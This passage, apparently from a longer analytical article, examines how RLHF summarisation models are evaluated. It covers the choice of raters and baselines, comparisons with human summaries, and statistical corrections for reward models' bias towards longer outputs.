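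In Jha's data, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap ranks only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them. The difference between shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a swap is very unlikely across a gap of 11 points but plausible across a gap of 1 point. The gaps in this ranking, from top to bottom, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha calculates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, though they kept their order.

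When Jha repeatedly drew new samples of items from the data, at least one model changed place in 28% of them. The risk grows quickly with the number of models, because more models in the same range of win rates have smaller gaps between them. Jha estimates that changing the pool of raters would move at least one model 86% of the time in a ranking of ten models, and almost always in a ranking of twenty. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spread and that their win rates shift independently, and they rely on shifts measured in only six models. But the basic argument is sound, so a stable ranking of a few models is weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter.

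Shifts of this size would not overturn the main result of OpenAI's 2020 study, in which 18 points separated the small RLHF model from the large supervised baseline. But the six models in MultiPref existed before the raters compared their answers, so they could not have learned from those comparisons. By contrast, an RLHF summariser has learned the preferences of the raters who test it, so where those raters disagree with other readers, the differences tend to favour the summariser instead of cancelling out. In 2019, the raters' preference for copied sentences repeatedly helped the copying model. Jha suspects that reward models are vulnerable because they learn from individual choices rather than averages, but did not test this.

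### Researchers as raters

Researchers can judge the summaries themselves instead of hiring people. They know the task and will usually take it seriously. Ziegler and colleagues often checked their models this way because they knew they would at least try to do the job honestly. But they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results, and published only the accuracy checks on 30 texts from each collection.

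One author made all the judgments behind a headline result in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), according to an appendix. The main text attributes them to "human evaluators". The researchers trained GPT-3 on summaries that another model had revised in response to written feedback. On 100 new Reddit posts, the trained model had a win rate of 51% against the posters' own TL;DRs, with ties counted as half a win and a standard error of 5 points.

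That author may have been fair, but readers have no second rater's judgments to compare. The usual safeguard is blinding, which means hiding which system wrote each summary and shuffling the order. Blinding prevents raters from favouring a system because of its name, whether on purpose or not, but it works less well if they can recognise the system's style. One of the revised summaries used by Scheurer and colleagues begins "The original poster is feeling weird", while the poster's own version ends "but I feel uncomfortable too soon?" Somebody who had spent weeks on the project could tell them apart without labels.

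Blinding also can't remove an idea of what a summary should be that raters share with the people who wrote the feedback. Two of the authors wrote the feedback, and in one published example they called a summary good but said it "should mention more details". A model trained on such feedback will tend to include more detail, and a colleague who also likes detail will prefer its summaries even if she doesn't know who wrote them.

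Authors don't always judge differently from outsiders. Jha also compared the judgments of the people who built MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, with those of experts they had recruited. The two groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous, about the same rate as between experts and crowdworkers in the other dataset. Both groups again ranked the six models in the same order, though this is no more reassuring than it was in the other dataset.

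### Carelessness or taste?

One reason to train raters towards the researchers' judgments is that untrained work can be very poor. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the work they received because the crowdworkers had finished in under 25 seconds, often giving every summary a 10. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants, for instance for copying text from the task instead of writing an explanation. Both teams had already restricted the work to people with approval ratings of at least 95%. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), on finding good crowdworkers to judge summaries, also concludes that a simple qualification filter is not enough. Checking raters' answers against the researchers' own is an obvious way to find those who aren't reading, and feedback helps the others notice errors they would have missed.

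A careful rater can still disagree with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman whose mother left when she was 14. She is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and worries that she will burst into tears and offend her. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other says only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

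Both groups were careful, but they disagreed about whether a small error is worse than a large omission. The answer may depend on what a reader wants the summary for. If researchers always side with the first group and dismiss raters who don't, raters will agree more often and the win rates will look more precise, but they will be less informative about readers who would have sided with the second group.

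Agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two kinds of rater. In the study by Gooding and colleagues, one of the six raters had an average kappa of 0.44, while the others ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. Selecting raters for consistency might have excluded that person. The team then switched to a new batch of documents and a new interface that let raters pick several summaries in order of preference. Agreement fell for almost everybody, and the former outlier now had the third-highest average of the six.

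In the same study, all six raters said that a new tool for highlighting words was useful, but one of them never used it. Gooding and colleagues suggest that raters may have felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs. Raters who know that their employer values agreement could similarly start choosing the summary they expect the researchers to prefer. This is harmless if the goal is to reproduce the researchers' standard, but it is a problem if the researchers present the result as what people in general prefer.

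A better way to find careless raters is to give raters some items twice. Someone who isn't reading will often contradict themselves, while someone with unusual but consistent preferences will make the same choice again. The test is imperfect, since even the experts scored identical summaries inconsistently, but it doesn't penalize raters for disagreeing with the researchers.

OpenAI's data give another reason not to discard dissenting raters too quickly. The reward model did not become more accurate when Stiennon and colleagues left out the choices of raters who had agreed with the researchers less often.

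## Does the result depend on what the model is compared with?

Even with careful raters, a model's win rate rises both when the model improves and when researchers compare it with something weaker. OpenAI's 2020 study usually compared its models' summaries with the reference summaries. On news articles, however, raters judged the reference summaries to be worse than even the article's first three sentences.

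### Beaten by the first three sentences

Stiennon and colleagues report that raters gave the lead-3 program an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality, against 5.54 for the CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries. Lead-3's summaries were about 50% longer, so they could cover more. But when the researchers used a regression to estimate lead-3's score at the references' average length, they got 5.68, still slightly above the references' score.

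They suspected that the raters had made a mistake, so they went through a sample of 143 judgments themselves. In 20 cases the raters had preferred lead-3 by three points or more, and in only 7 had they preferred the reference by that much. The raters' explanations for the 20 cases made sense. Thirteen of the references left out one of the article's key points. The websites' editors often wrote for someone who had already seen the headline, and the dataset doesn't include headlines. Ten references contained information that wasn't in the article, which to a rater looks the same as something made up. (At least three had both faults.)

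Leaving out these 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, which is most of the original gap of 0.69. Dropping only the cases that went badly for the references is bound to raise their score, but the size of the change shows how much one bad reference in seven can lower the average.

The table compares lead-3 and the references with three models that summarised the same kind of article. T5 is a language model from Google.

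| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences, copied | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, trained on the reference summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI's 6.7B supervised model, trained on the reference summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| OpenAI's 6.7B RLHF model, trained on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |

T5 scored higher than the reference summaries it had learned to imitate, at almost the same length and without any human feedback. It copied heavily from the articles, which probably kept it from adding the kind of outside information that editors had added to the references. So scoring higher than these references doesn't show that human feedback improved a news summariser. To show that, researchers have to compare the summariser with a model trained the same way but without the feedback.

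### From two win rates to a head-to-head estimate

In OpenAI's experiments on Reddit posts, raters preferred the 1.3B RLHF model's summaries to the posters' TL;DRs 61% of the time, and the 13B supervised baseline's summaries to the TL;DRs 43% of the time. Neither win rate measures how often raters would prefer the RLHF model's summary to the supervised model's if they saw the two side by side.

A common way to estimate this is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single number for its strength. The difference between two strengths determines how often one system beats the other, through the same S-shaped curve that OpenAI's reward model uses for pairs of summaries. If system A has strength *a* and system B has strength *b*, and A beats B with probability *p*, then

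ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b*

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Only differences matter, so the references' strength can be set to 0. The models' strengths are then

- RLHF model: ln(0.61 / 0.39) = 0.447
- Supervised baseline: ln(0.43 / 0.57) = −0.282

The difference in log-odds is 0.447 − (−0.282) = 0.729, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.729) = 0.67, so raters should prefer the RLHF model's summary about 67% of the time. The 6.7B RLHF model won 70% against the references, and the same calculation gives it a win rate of about 76% against the supervised baseline.

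The model also gives a rough idea of how much the choice of TL;DRs mattered. The researchers later found that their reward model scored the TL;DRs they had filtered out, for instance because they were too short, more than 0.5 points lower on average. Reward-model scores are on the log-odds scale, so an opponent that is 0.5 points weaker adds 0.5 to each model's log-odds of winning. Against such TL;DRs, the RLHF model's win rate would rise from 61% to 72%, and the supervised baseline's from 43% to 55%. The supervised baseline would then also have "beaten" human-written summaries, although neither model had changed, and the estimate for the two models head to head would still be 67%. (The reward model is biased towards longer summaries, so it may exaggerate how bad the short TL;DRs were.)

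All of these estimates assume that a single number can describe a system's strength, whatever it is compared with. The win rates don't guarantee this. Suppose one perfectly consistent rater judges summaries of 100 posts. She prefers the RLHF model's summary to the TL;DR on 61 posts, and the supervised baseline's on 43 of those 61 and no others. On the 18 posts where only the RLHF model beats the TL;DR, it must also beat the baseline. On the other 82, both models beat the TL;DR or both lose to it, so those comparisons don't show which model is better. The baseline could have the better summary on all 82 or on none, so the RLHF model's win rate against it could be anything from 18% to 100%.

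Neither extreme is likely, but the 67% could realistically be too low or too high. If TL;DRs range from useless to excellent, both models will beat the useless ones and lose to the excellent ones, which hides some of the difference between the models. The RLHF model would then win more than 67% of head-to-head comparisons. It would win less than 67% if raters notice different faults depending on the opponent. For example, a small model might include more of the post than the author's TL;DR does but get an occasional detail wrong. A rater may mostly notice the extra content when comparing its summary with a thin TL;DR, but mostly notice the error when comparing it with a larger model's summary that contains the same points.

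OpenAI's training data could be used for a rough test of whether indirect comparisons predict direct ones. The data include 423 comparisons of two earlier 1.3B RLHF models with reference summaries, 104 of the 6.7B supervised baseline with reference summaries, and 431 of those RLHF models with that baseline. The first two sets could be used to predict the result of the third, and the prediction could then be checked against the actual result. The prediction would be imprecise because the second set has only 104 comparisons.

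A direct comparison would probably also show that raters prefer the smaller RLHF model's summaries. But the 67% figure is an estimate from a model of how comparisons work, so quoting it as a result from raters would be misleading.

### The baseline that OpenAI couldn't afford

The supervised baselines were built with reasonable care. One of OpenAI's supervised models, trained on the news summaries, got slightly better ROUGE scores than the best systems of mid-2019. The researchers did train the Reddit baselines with lower numerical precision than the other models and forgot to correct for this, but they estimate that it reduced the baselines' performance by less than a 20% increase in model size would have raised it.

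A much bigger difference is that the RLHF models had better data. The supervised baseline learned only from TL;DRs, while the RLHF models also learned from more than 64,000 judgments by the raters. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that in a fair comparison, the raters would have spent a similar amount of time writing good summaries for the supervised model to imitate, but they decided this was too expensive.

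If writing a good summary took three times as long as judging a pair, labelers could have written more than 21,000 new summaries in the time they spent on the comparisons. A model trained on those summaries might have matched the RLHF model or fallen far short of it.

There is some evidence that better examples would have helped. To test the reward model, OpenAI had raters make minimal edits to improve existing summaries, which were either references or written by a supervised baseline. Other raters preferred the edited version about 85% of the time, without knowing which version had been edited. The raters could therefore produce better text than the supervised models had been learning from, often by changing a few words. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, also conclude that low-quality references had made fine-tuned models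 perform worse in earlier studies.

OpenAI replies that feedback should scale better to tasks where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time. This is plausible, since most people can tell which of two legal briefs is clearer without being able to write either. But the argument doesn't apply to TL;DRs, which are short and easy to write, so paying people for demonstrations might have worked well for them.

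The 2020 results show that raters judged a model trained on TL;DRs to be much better after it was also trained with human feedback, but they don't establish that raters' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

### Are the models better than people?

Over the next few years, language models became good enough to summarise from a written instruction, with no special training on summaries. Researchers then disagreed about whether these models summarised better than human writers, and much of the disagreement was about which human summaries to use for comparison.

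In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had raters compare summaries by GPT-3 with those by BRIO, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, and T0, a model trained to follow instructions for many tasks. Raters clearly preferred GPT-3 on articles from both CNN and the BBC. T0 came last on CNN articles, but raters preferred it to BRIO on BBC articles, often because BRIO's summaries were misleading or wrong. BRIO had learned to summarise BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that Goyal and colleagues consider largely unsuitable for training such models. Beating a model that imitates bad references is weak evidence of quality. Beating other models also doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote better summaries than people did.

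*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against human-written summaries on five tasks: summarising single news articles, groups of articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarising English news in Chinese. Each task had 50 items, and two graduate students compared every pair of summaries for each item. Raters preferred the large models' summaries to the human-written ones on all five tasks. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

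They used recent texts so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, but they collected the human summaries in the same ways as the older datasets had. For single news articles, they followed the method behind the CNN and Daily Mail collection. For the Chinese task, they put the English reference summaries through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the result. Raters marked sentences containing errors or unsupported information, and found 62 in the human summaries of groups of articles and only 5 in GPT-4's. Most of the 62 contained information that wasn't in the source, the same problem that OpenAI had found in its news references. A person summarising a few articles is unlikely to add outside information to nearly every summary, so many of these texts probably weren't written as summaries of exactly the articles that the raters saw.

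Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers for new summaries of news articles. Raters judged the models' summaries about as good as the freelancers', despite large differences in style, such as how much they paraphrased. The researchers concluded that poor reference summaries had led earlier studies to underestimate human performance.

*Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models (2023)* describes an experiment in which raters compared several summaries of each article with a new reference summary, written to cover the key elements of the story. They scored each summary from −3 to 3, with the new reference counting as 0. GPT-3 scored higher than almost all of the datasets' original references and the other models, but lower than the new references. Researchers could have reported that GPT-3 wrote better summaries than people if they had compared it only with the original references,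 but they would have reported the opposite if they had used only the new ones.

OpenAI had no summaries of its Reddit posts by careful writers who had read the company's criteria, so it is unknown how summaries from its RLHF models would have compared.

### The 2026 reversal

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found that raters preferred human references to summaries by five leading models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The references' win rates against individual models ranged from 66% to 90%.

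The researchers chose five datasets for their variety and difficulty: Chinese web novels, scientific papers to be explained to the general public, sets of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, and European Union legislation in 24 languages. For each of the 1,820 items, three raters saw the source and six summaries in random order, one written by a person and five by the models. The raters weren't told that any summary was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. The win rates come from these rankings.

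Human summaries scored higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but summaries by GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones for coherence.

The models might have seen the datasets' references in training, so Liu and colleagues also collected new ones. They gave 81 crowdworkers the same instructions as the models and up to two hours per summary, and obtained 24 summaries for each dataset. They report score differences, not win rates. On all five datasets, the crowdworkers' summaries outscored the models' in informativeness and faithfulness by more than the original references did. On the scientific papers, for instance, the lead in informativeness was 0.43 points, compared with 0.34 for the original references.

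This part of the study deserves some scepticism. The instructions for the web novels warn that a text may be more than 100,000 characters long. To read one that long in two hours, a crowdworker would have to read over 800 characters a minute and would have no time left to write. Yet the new summaries of novels did better against the models on informativeness than the original synopses by human editors did. The crowdworkers may have been good at skimming. But the raters faced the same long novels, so they may also have had trouble telling whether a summary was complete. The researchers banned AI tools but don't describe a way of checking that the crowdworkers complied.

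### Why did the results conflict?

The table shows which human summaries each study used and how they did against the models.

| Study | Human summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | References collected by the older datasets' methods | Raters preferred the models |
| *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* | The datasets' own references | GPT-3 scored higher than almost all |
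| *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* | New summaries covering the key elements | GPT-3 scored lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | New summaries by freelance writers | About equal |
| Liu and colleagues | References from five other datasets | Raters preferred the human summaries |
| Liu and colleagues | New summaries by crowdworkers | Larger human lead in informativeness and faithfulness |

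Liu and colleagues mainly blame the question that earlier raters had to answer. They argue that when raters only pick the summary they prefer overall, a fluent summary can win even if it leaves out important information. But the study's own win rates also come from overall judgments, and its raters favoured the human summaries. If fluency decided such judgments, GPT and Claude should have done much better, since raters found their summaries more coherent. The argument could still be partly right, because these raters ranked the summaries only after scoring informativeness and faithfulness, which may have made them give more weight to content. The researchers could have tested this by asking some raters for the ranking alone.

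The references better explain the conflict with Pu and colleagues. An official summary of an EU law or an editor's synopsis of a novel is meant to inform people who haven't read the original, whereas a bullet point on a news website only has to work next to a headline. The crowdworkers' success, taken at face value, also fits this explanation, because they had the same instructions as the models and so were writing for the task that the raters would judge. They probably weren't better writers than professional editors.

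Reference quality can't explain everything. The freelancers' summaries were also newly written for the comparison, yet they only tied with those of much older models. The difference may come from the texts being summarized. A news article is short and usually puts its main points first, whereas the writer summarizing a novel or a long paper has to choose from material scattered across many pages. When Liu and colleagues used AI judges to score summaries of the scientific papers, the human lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 for the longest. This supports the explanation, to the extent that the AI judges can be trusted.

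The two studies also used different raters. Pu and colleagues used two graduate students per task. Liu and colleagues tested 787 people and kept the 167 whose scores on all four scales were close enough to those of experts with doctorates. As with OpenAI's raters, this selection makes the result reflect the experts' priorities. In Gillick and Liu's study, experts were less impressed than crowdworkers by readable summaries with poor content, so the selection may have favoured the human summaries.

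The rules on outside information may also have favored the original human writers. Raters in the 2026 study could accept a claim that wasn't in the source if reliable references supported it, whereas in the 2020 study any such claim limited a summary's accuracy score to 5 out of 7. The models were told not to add information on four of the five datasets, but the original writers were not. However, the crowdworkers received the same instructions as the models and had a larger lead over them than the original writers did, so this can't be the main reason for the human lead.

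Bad prompts are unlikely to explain the models' losses. On 120 items, Liu and colleagues tried a one-sentence instruction, more random sampling, and prompts that made the models list the main claims first or correct their own drafts. The human win rate stayed between 66% and 75% for informativeness and between 64% and 74% for faithfulness. The models did worst on both measures with the one-sentence instruction, so the detailed prompts in the main study had, if anything, helped them.

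The references and the difficulty of the texts therefore seem to be the most important differences between the studies, and the choice of raters may also matter. The studies differed in all of these and in their models, so we can only guess the size of each effect. A cleaner experiment would use both short news articles and long documents. The same raters would compare one model's summaries with the existing references and with new ones by writers who had the same instructions as the model.

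## How much of the gain is due to longer summaries?

The RLHF models in OpenAI's 2020 study wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users did, and a longer summary can include more of the post. The reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, and Stiennon and colleagues report that their RLHF models tended to write close to the upper limit. A few words can make a difference in summaries this short. In the invented example about the deposit, the student's TL;DR has nine words and the model's summary has 14. The model's summary leaves out the two months, but it adds that the landlord isn't answering and includes the question about small claims court.

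The researchers removed very short and very long TL;DRs, partly so that enough references would be about as long as the models' summaries to allow a comparison at equal length. They concede that any trade-off between brevity and coverage within those limits is arbitrary.

### The 2020 adjustment

To estimate how the models would have done at equal length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' comparisons. It predicts which summary a rater prefers from the identities of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In the notation used above for the Bradley-Terry model, the formula is

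ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* + *c* · ln(*L*<sub>A</sub> / *L*<sub>B</sub>)

where

- *p* is the probability that a rater prefers system A's summary to system B's,
- *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two systems,
- *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the lengths of the two summaries, and
- *c* measures how much extra length helps a summary from a given system.

The regression can separate *c* from the strengths because lengths vary from post to post. If the RLHF model wins more often on posts where its summary is much longer than the reference, *c* will be positive. The researchers then set the length ratio to 1. Its logarithm is 0, so the last term disappears, leaving only the difference in strength.

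Controlling for length in a regression lowered the RLHF models' win rates against the references by about 5 points, which took the 6.7B model from 70% to about 65%. Its log-odds of winning fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for 0.23 in the regression. Between two otherwise equal systems, an advantage of that size would give the one with longer summaries a win rate of 56%.

Stiennon and colleagues also estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7B RLHF model and the supervised baseline of the same size. That is probably more than the 5 points by which the RLHF model's win rate falls after adjusting for length. If the 6.7B baseline won about 43% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, as the 13B one did, the gap was 27 points and length explains about 9 of them. The other 4 points would then come from a rise in the baseline's adjusted win rate, which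 makes sense if its summaries were shorter than the references.

The formula has a single *c*, so using it means assuming that extra length helps every system equally. The researchers also plotted the results by summary length, which doesn't require that assumption. The 6.7B RLHF model beat both the supervised baseline and the references at every length plotted. This is good evidence that length wasn't the only reason it won.

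### A larger share in Google's experiment

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared an RLHF model with a supervised baseline. They used the same Reddit posts and OpenAI's published comparisons, but trained their own models at Google and hired their own raters. They also trained a model on choices made by a language model instead of people, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). On average, the RLHF summaries had 161 characters and the RLAIF summaries 164, about 30 characters (five or six words) more than the baseline's 132.

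For each pair of systems, Lee and colleagues fitted a regression on the ratio of the summaries' lengths and took its prediction for a ratio of 1, when the summaries are equally long. The table shows their results next to OpenAI's. Both sets of results are based on judgments by human raters.

| Comparison | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: 6.7B RLHF model against references | 70% | about 65% |
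| Lee and colleagues: RLHF model against supervised baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Lee and colleagues: the same comparison in another experiment | 74% | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues: RLAIF model against supervised baseline | 71% | 59% |

In the first of Google's experiments, adjusting for length lowered the RLHF model's win rate from 73% to 61%, so length accounted for about half of its lead over an even split. In the other, the win rate fell from 74% to 67%, so length accounted for less than a third of the lead. The two win rates differed by one point before the adjustment but by six points after it, so a length-controlled win rate may be considerably less precise than the win rate it corrects. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it depends on the regression correctly estimating how length affects preferences.

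The RLHF models stayed ahead in every row of the table, but that isn't guaranteed. Lee and colleagues also trained on a different collection of human preferences and found no meaningful improvement over the supervised baseline after correcting for length.

### Where the adjustment breaks down

The length limits ensured that the models' summaries and the references overlapped in length on Reddit, but there was hardly any overlap on the news articles, where the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries averaged 175 characters, with a standard deviation of 30, and the references averaged 314. Because raters had scored these summaries from 1 to 7, Stiennon and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how much a system's score rises for every 100 additional characters.

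For the 6.7B RLHF model, the estimate is 0.87 points per 100 characters, but the regression includes essentially no summaries as long as the references. Their length of 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above the model's average. Extrapolating to that length would add 139 characters and 1.21 points, raising the model's score from 5.25 to 6.46. That is well above the score of the references (5.54) and even above that of the copied first three sentences of the article (6.23).

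The table applies the same calculation to four systems, first at the references' average length and then at the 6.7B RLHF model's.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length | Score | Gain per 100 characters | Predicted score at 314 characters | Predicted score at 175 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B RLHF model | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 | 6.75 | 4.98 |
| 6.7B RLHF model | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 | 6.46 | 5.25 |
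| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.91 | 5.50 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 | 5.54 | 5.35 |

The two RLHF models have the highest predicted scores at 314 characters and the lowest at 175. At 314 characters, the smaller model is improbably ahead of the larger. The predictions are clearly wrong at 475 characters, the length of the copied sentences, where the 6.7B RLHF model would score 7.86 on a scale that ends at 7.

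The likely reason is that extra length helps less as summaries get longer. A summary of 175 characters may lack one of the article's main points, so another sentence can help a lot, but a summary of 300 characters probably has most of them already. A straight line fitted to short summaries can't capture this. The predictions at 175 characters are somewhat more reliable, since the lengths of the references and of T5's summaries vary much more, but they could also be wrong. For example, editors may write short bullet points for simple stories, which are easier to summarise well.

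Stiennon and colleagues conclude only that their models would probably score higher with longer summaries. That is plausible, but the regression can't show how much higher, or whether the models would overtake the references. The researchers could have tested this by having raters score longer summaries from the models.

### The reward model's taste for length

The raters mildly preferred longer summaries. When they chose between two Reddit summaries by the same model, they picked the longer one 54% to 57% of the time. The 6.7B reward model scored the longer summary higher in 60% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised baseline and 60% of pairs from the RLHF model, compared with 57% and 56% for the raters. On pairs from the 1.3B baseline, both figures were 54%.

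The 6.7B reward model's bias towards longer summaries is clearer in the test with summaries that raters had edited to improve them. When the edit shortened a summary, other raters preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit lengthened a summary, the appendix reports almost identical rates, 88.6% for the raters and 89.2% for the reward model.

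The researchers also had the reward models score a post's title as its summary, written either once or twice. Repeating the title adds only length, yet the 6.7B reward model scored the repeated version higher about 42% of the time. The 1.3B reward model did so only 15% of the time, so making the model larger did not fix this problem.

Even a small bias towards length matters, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score, and writing more is easier than choosing better content. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this effect in three tasks other than summarisation: answering general questions, answering technical questions, and dialogue. Human raters supplied the preferences only for general questions. The preferences for technical answers came from upvotes on a website, and a program generated those for dialogue. RLHF made the answers longer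 in all three tasks, and for general questions they grew from 100 tokens to 230.

The researchers grouped the answers into 20-token bands by length and checked how much the reward model's scores had risen within each band. Improvement at equal length accounted for 2% of the rise for general questions, 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. The rest came from longer answers. These shares describe the reward models' scores, not judges' preferences. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same band. With a stronger penalty for drift, which kept the answers shorter, that share was 15%.

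Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to how reward models learn. Raters had preferred the longer of two answers to general questions only 55.7% of the time. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. The reward model learned little from most training examples, and its most confident predictions, including wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

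The researchers then balanced the training data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. For general questions, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better for technical questions, where the resulting model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF and AI judges preferred its answers to the standard RLHF model's 57% of the time.

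### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for being close to a target length. AI judges compared the results with answers by the supervised models:

| Training or selection method | General questions | Dialogue | Technical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| Reward for length only | 56% | 64% | 59% |
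| Longest of eight answers by the supervised model | 48% | 52% | 57% |

Training for length alone did about as well as training on preferences. AI judges often favour longer answers, so human raters might have seen a bigger difference between the two. But as the bottom row shows, for general questions and dialogue, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than training for length, and the judges liked it less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drift discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to fill the space with more descriptive text. If so, rewarding length also improved the content indirectly.

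### Length control for AI judges

AlpacaEval, a test for chatbots, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change the result. A version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 50% against itself. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

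"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" uses a correction similar to OpenAI's. It fits a logistic regression with terms for each model's strength, the difference in length, and how hard each instruction is for the opponent, then sets the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. The length term levels off as the difference grows, so a very long answer gains little over a long one, which avoids some of the problems of a linear term. After the correction, the win rates for the concise and detailed versions were 41.9% and 51.6%.

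The corrected ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the increase could still be due to chance. The higher correlation suggests that the AI judge had valued length more than people do, although the voters may like long answers too.

A regression of this kind can inflate the scores of bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The judge rightly gave the altered set a win rate of 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9%. Because the truncated answers lost and the full ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large length effects reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three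 times too high.

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied a simpler version of the method, without the difficulty term, to chatbot answers tailored to individual users. But the method doesn't fully remove the influence of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

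### Is length a distortion or part of the improvement?

Training made the summaries longer, and the longer summaries won more often, so length is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Dubois and colleagues treat it that way. Removing its influence therefore changes the question to whether training would have improved the summaries if their length had stayed the same. Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor, but strictly speaking, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and its effect, as age influences both how much medicine people take and how ill they are.

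There is a good case for not correcting for length. A rater who prefers the model's summary of the deposit dispute because it mentions court is responding to useful information, which takes words to convey. The regression only uses the summaries' lengths, so it can't distinguish those words from padding and may subtract part of a real improvement. OpenAI had also asked for the best possible summary in under 48 tokens, so a model that used most of them was following the rules.

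OpenAI could have gotten longer summaries without human feedback, and with almost no extra work, by training a supervised model on only the longer TL;DRs. If that would have produced a third of the gain, it is misleading to credit the whole gain to learning from human judgments. The raters also had little reason to mind a few extra words, because they had to read the whole post anyway. Someone who reads a TL;DR to avoid reading the post might value brevity more.

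The 70% figure better predicts which summaries these raters would choose. The 65% figure is more relevant to the claim that human feedback taught the model to summarise better, though it may slightly understate the improvement if the model's extra words were well chosen.

Researchers could avoid much of this guesswork by having the RLHF model and the supervised baseline write to the same length, and asking raters to compare them at, say, 24, 36 and 48 tokens. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends stating the length in the instruction, and Lee and colleagues suggest training the models to write summaries of similar length. Cutting off finished summaries wouldn't work, because it would penalise whichever model writes longer ones.

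Such an experiment would test whether the RLHF model selects and words its content better when it can't include more. Several lengths are necessary because the result may vary with length. A model that has learned to write 45-token summaries might do well at 48 tokens but struggle at 24, where it has to leave out more.

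## Does the question put to raters change the winner?

Even when two summaries are equally long, which one wins can depend on what researchers ask the raters, and there is no standard format for the question. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) surveyed papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented new summarisation systems and found 95 evaluations by human raters. Raters used Likert scales in 43 of these and compared pairs in 14. In most of the others, they ranked more than two summaries or answered questions about the text. Raters most often judged content (65 evaluations), and they gave an overall verdict in only 23.

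### Side by side or one at a time?

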